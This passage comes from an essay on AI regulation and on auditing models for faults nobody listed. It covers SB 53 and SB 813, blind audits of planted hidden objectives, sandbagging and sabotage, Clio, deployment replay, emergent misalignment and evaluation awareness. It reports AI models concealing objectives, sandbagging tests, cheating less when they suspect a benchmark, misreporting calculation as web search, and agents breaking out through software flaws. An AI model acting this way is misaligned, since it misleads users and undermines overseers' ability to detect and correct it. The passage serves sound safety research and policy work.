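That is a reasonable answer for cyber risk, since OpenAI tested for it. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older policy includes no assessment of it. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires developers to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks. No court has ruled on the complaint.

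An earlier dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's own rules. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it rated the model's cyber capability as high. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, but conceded that its policy was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

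"It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune. Critics can check precise promises more easily than vague ones, so SB 53 gives companies a reason to be vague unless the state insists on detail. For example, the Midas Project could find the missing tiers only because OpenAI had promised them.

California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which are much more general than SB 53. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.

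### Whether planning rules work

The best evidence comes from pollution laws. By the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans for reducing it, though several did not require them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) used data on about 31,000 factories to compare changes in toxic releases between states with and without such laws.

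Bennear found that the laws reduced releases by about 30 percent. If similar plants elsewhere had cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 80, for example, plants under a planning law would have cut theirs to about 56. Plants under the laws were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law. Factories may have run out of cheap improvements by then.

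This result suggests that even a duty to write a plan can change what firms do. But the states that adopted the laws may have differed in other ways, and the factories reported their own releases. The bigger problem in applying the result to AI is that the chemicals were already on a government list. The factories had to find better ways to control known hazards, so the study does not show that planning helps firms find unknown ones.

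Evidence about AI developers is thinner and less favourable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. They also found that nearly every company lacked a systematic way to identify unknown risks.

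A company may do more than its written framework describes, so a low score could understate its real effort. The Midas Project's work suggests that companies can also do less than their frameworks describe. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Model Republic, 2026), the group argues that companies' commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project is a campaigning group that looks for violations, so its cases cannot show how often companies keep their promises.

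There is no clear public example of a framework leading a developer to name a risk outside the specified list. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives risk tiers for the Code's four risks and no others. OpenAI did add emotional reliance to its standard tests in October 2025, but that followed months of public complaints and a lawsuit over a death. Developers may have named other risks in their confidential reports to the AI Office. The Office could settle the question by publishing a list of any such risks without naming the companies.

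### Independent verification

Critics of management-based regulation expect firms to write impressive plans and then make little effort to look for risks. The usual remedy is an independent check of their work. California's Senate Bill 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a system for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the statute.

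A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for these organisations and the procedures for suspending them. Each organisation must then report yearly on its methods, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation, so the first reports might not arrive until 2029. The law does not require developers to hire one. A developer may want an audit anyway, because if someone sues over harm from the model, a court can consider the audit as evidence, though not as decisive.

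In his executive order of 18 September, Newsom told officials to speed up independent oversight. He also told them to consider placing verifiers inside frontier companies and making verification mandatory for the frameworks and risk assessments that SB 53 requires, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). The November recommendations include independent testing, but they still need legislation.

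SB 813 lets a developer pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying for a favorable result, but a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a stronger arrangement on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Under the ordinary system, plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. California could copy most of this by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a fee on developers.

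The Gujarat auditors, though, knew which pollutants to measure. A verifier can easily check whether OpenAI assigned the tiers it promised, but it is much harder to judge whether a developer has searched well enough for a danger that nobody has described. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are not yet evaluation methods for loss of control or certified assessors to apply them. One practical check would be to plant a hidden fault in a test copy of a model and see whether the developer's team finds it.

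## Experiments in finding failures nobody specified

Researchers have already planted hidden flaws in models to see who can find them. In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a flaw, and a second team examines the model without knowing what the flaw is, which takes much the same skill as finding an unlisted hazard.

### Blind audits by human teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. It learned to exploit the mistakes of a second model that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer does. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from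 that of skill, but the training data included documents about the scorer's mistakes, so a team that could search the data had a large advantage.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem set by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A model is sandbagging if it does worse on a test than it could. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. Some of the other three had harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives, that could mislead an auditor.

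In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed a sandbagging model and flagged all three healthy ones. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

These auditors knew what kind of flaw to look for, which nobody does with an unlisted hazard. But the people who built the models were trying to fool them, whereas an accidental fault isn't designed to escape detection. The auditors' best method was to train each model briefly on a correct answer and see whether its scores jumped. This always restored a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for proving it.

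Anthropic had more success with an easier test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company without training them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of two healthy models. The result is encouraging, but five models are too few to estimate the true detection and false-alarm rates well. An auditor who catches 37 percent of saboteurs will catch three in a row about 5 percent of the time, and one who wrongly flags 77 percent of healthy models will clear two in a row about as often.

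### Automated auditors

Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested an AI agent on the hidden-objective problem. The agent succeeded in 13 percent of attempts and tended to fixate on its first theory. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

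*AuditBench* tests the same idea on 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and trained four models to show each, using different methods. One behaviour is constant flattery, and another is a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of the models rarely admit to the behaviour when asked.

An AI agent chats with a model, with a fixed limit on how much text the agent can write, and lists ten guesses about what is wrong with the model. Another AI model judges whether any guess is right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tools, more than 11,000 in total.

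| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model had to use in its answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

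In the three best methods, a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same methods, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools that examine a model's internal activity improved results on some models and worsened them on others. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the audited model. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits of the easiest group and 22.2 percent of audits of the hardest.

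The Petri result is the most relevant to hazard lists because it shows that a list of likely problems can make an auditor look less carefully for anything else. Petri works from written descriptions of scenarios, and its default set mostly concerns high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read its transcripts were much better at noticing that a model gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 audits, against 17 without Petri). But they became worse at finding a model that withheld information to protect animals (37 audits, against 60 without Petri). They questioned the model about a third as often as other agents did, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

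The agents also found evidence more easily than they understood it. Petri's summaries of one model plainly described enthusiasm that grew during a conversation, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

These success rates don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. Even a successful audit could include nine wrong guesses alongside the right one. A developer auditing a real model would have to investigate all ten without knowing which was right.

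A later study suggests that auditors mostly find what a model mentions. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports automated audits of 163 models with planted biases in a medical setting. The auditing agents found racial bias most often, then gender bias, and age bias least often. Auditors without access to a model's internals succeeded more often when the model mentioned its bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

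### Grouping conversations without preset categories

Other methods start from what people actually do with a model. Anthropic's Clio, which *Clio* (2024) introduced, sorts large numbers of real conversations into groups that nobody has defined beforehand. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes short descriptions of it, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done. It has instructions to leave out personal details.
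2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. It then uses k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centre points among the conversations, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. A language model names and summarises each group, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy. An analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.
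4. Another language model checks each summary for private information and scores it from 1 to 5.

Clio's tree, unlike the tree of diseases that drug regulators scan, comes from the conversations themselves, so a new use of the model can appear as a new branch. In 2024 Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines. The pattern across accounts broke the company's rules even though no single conversation did.

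Clio's tree has no equivalent of a diagnosis, though, because it shows what people asked for but seldom what happened to them afterwards. Grouping by topic would also have been a poor way to notice the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the flattery was spread across business plans, poems and medical worries. An analyst would have had to ask for a description of the chatbot's tone, and so would have needed to suspect a problem with it already.

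The privacy protections also hide rare events. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, Clio removes groups with few conversations or users, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. If a new harm occurs in one conversation in 50,000, a sample of a million will contain about 20 cases, and Clio will delete them even if it puts them all in one group. A company could let a few cleared employees see the small groups, though this would weaken privacy.

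### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Clio can find a problem only once people are using the model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to use real conversations to look for problems before release. The company takes recent conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, and strips out identifying details. It removes the old model's last reply from each conversation and has the unreleased model write a new one. Automated auditors then search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not seen before and count instances of known kinds. After release, OpenAI can compare its estimates with the model's actual behaviour.

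OpenAI tested a method for predicting how often its models misbehave, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 that covered several versions of GPT-5. For one version, it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before release; the other predictions were retrospective. Across all of them, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15, though the worst errors were closer to a factor of ten. When a misbehaviour became much more or less common between versions, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for standard tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

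The method also found a fault that was on no list, GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to users as a search. OpenAI named it "calculator hacking" and says the replayed conversations would have exposed it before release. The test was retrospective, since GPT-5.1 was already public. Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misbehaviour OpenAI identified in that traffic, so the method caught the only known case. If another new fault escaped both the replay and the later checks, nobody would have counted it as a miss.

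*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, the full paper, notes that the sample still has to contain the fault and the auditor still has to notice it. By the rule of three, OpenAI needs about 600,000 replies to have a 95 percent chance of including a fault that occurs once in 200,000. It does not expect the method to measure rarer faults.

The method also tests one reply at a time, so it would probably miss a harm that builds up over months. People may also use a new model in ways they never tried with the old one.

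Agents are harder to replay, because they act on files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI used 120,000 of its employees' sessions with agents based on GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, with another language model imitating the tools' responses. When the imitating model had enough information about the original session, a second model could barely tell its responses from real ones. This is safer than giving an untested agent live access. But OpenAI's agents reached the internet last summer through flaws in a real piece of software, and an imitation is unlikely to contain a flaw that nobody knows about.

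Outsiders can do a rougher version of the same test. When OpenAI tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that the public conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the same rate as in real use. An auditor without private data could therefore have found it.

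### A failure that researchers found by accident

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a surprising failure while studying a different question, whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then started giving hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including malicious advice and the claim that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions it did this about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

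The researchers published the result in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. The flawed code alone does not explain it. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile. Other training data can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent.

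Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones among them, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising even when they saw them listed, so they probably would not have thought to include them if a legislature had asked for a list of hazards.

Scientists have since made some progress in predicting the effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions drew much worse answers than others, and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training gave some indication of which ones would. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which one AI model reads the training data and reports any bad behaviour, how common it is, and whether a particular cue sets it off. A second model uses the report to score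 the known causes of emergent misalignment. A developer could run such a check before spending money on training. But researchers know those causes only because somebody first found the failure by chance.

### Why success on planted flaws may mislead

In every blind audit, somebody already knew the answer, unlike with emergent misalignment, which nobody planted. The 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* are ones that its designers thought worth worrying about. An auditor that finds many of them may do much worse with a failure that the auditor's own designers never imagined.

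Planted flaws may also be easier to locate inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while a fault that arises in ordinary training may be spread more widely. Taylor and colleagues give a reason why planted flaws may sometimes be harder to find. Their models had learned to sandbag directly, whereas a model that reasons its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its written reasoning.

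The two effects could partly cancel out, but there is no good way to measure this, because researchers know only about the natural faults that someone eventually found. A reasonable compromise would be to audit old models whose natural faults came to light later, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1. The auditors, whether people or AI models, would have to have never heard of the fault.

### Models that suspect a test

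An audit can also mislead if the model behaves differently because its situation looks like a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), said that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs.

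Some models can also do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for an auditor to read. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

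It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work at OpenAI. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, though one would expect them to do better if they were on their best behaviour. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test was for raised or lowered the score substantially, depending on whether the information was true.

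A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line had barely affected the previous version. The experiment covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the work "very tentative". Still, models may differ in how they respond, and a finding about last year's models may not hold for this year's.

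Developers publish more about how often models suspect a test than about the effects of that suspicion. Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little idea of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 showed so much awareness of testing that the evaluation company Apollo Research did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without many further experiments.

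Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100 percent of standard tests.

### What a regulator could require

A regulator that wants outsiders to find unlisted faults should give them more than a chat window. In Anthropic's experiment, the only team that failed had just that access, and UK AISI's auditors did better once they could train the models. The best methods in *AuditBench* do not look inside the model, but even they need controls that a public chatbot usually lacks. A law could therefore give auditors the right to those controls, the training data and a copy of the model that they may train. Developers would worry, with some reason, about theft and trade secrets, but auditors could work on the developers' machines.

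The EU's Code of Practice already asks for partly open-ended testing. A regulator could strengthen this by requiring a minimum number of hours, or of automated audits, in which the auditor starts with no list of hazards. The *AuditBench* results with Petri suggest doing these audits before the auditors read about known risks. Developers would record every odd finding and explain what they did about it. No experiment shows how many hours are enough, but 240 were too few for five models at UK AISI. Automated audits are cheap to repeat, so the main expense would be paying people to check false leads.

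Planted faults can test outside auditors as well as a developer's own team, and a regulator could publish the scores. The test should include some models with no planted faults, or an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging every model.

**Measuring test awareness.** Apollo Research (2026) notes that the Code of Practice already requires rigorous evaluations, and safety margins that allow for their limitations. A regulator could read this as requiring developers to estimate how much a model's behaviour changes when it is aware of being tested, and could demand a wider margin from developers who cannot. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in *Evaluation Awareness*, also wants developers to keep models' written reasoning readable. This could require developers to give up some capability if models that reason in another form turn out to be more capable.

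**Logs.** Auditors cannot replay conversations that a company has deleted. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats incident investigation as part of oversight, alongside audits and monitoring, and investigators need records too. A regulator could require developers to keep agents' transcripts and a random sample of conversations, labelled by model version. Keeping private conversations for longer creates its own risks, so it would make sense to keep them for a shorter period than records of internal tests, which contain little personal data. If OpenAI had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the first signs of the Hugging Face attack, from late May, would have been gone before anyone traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents in July.
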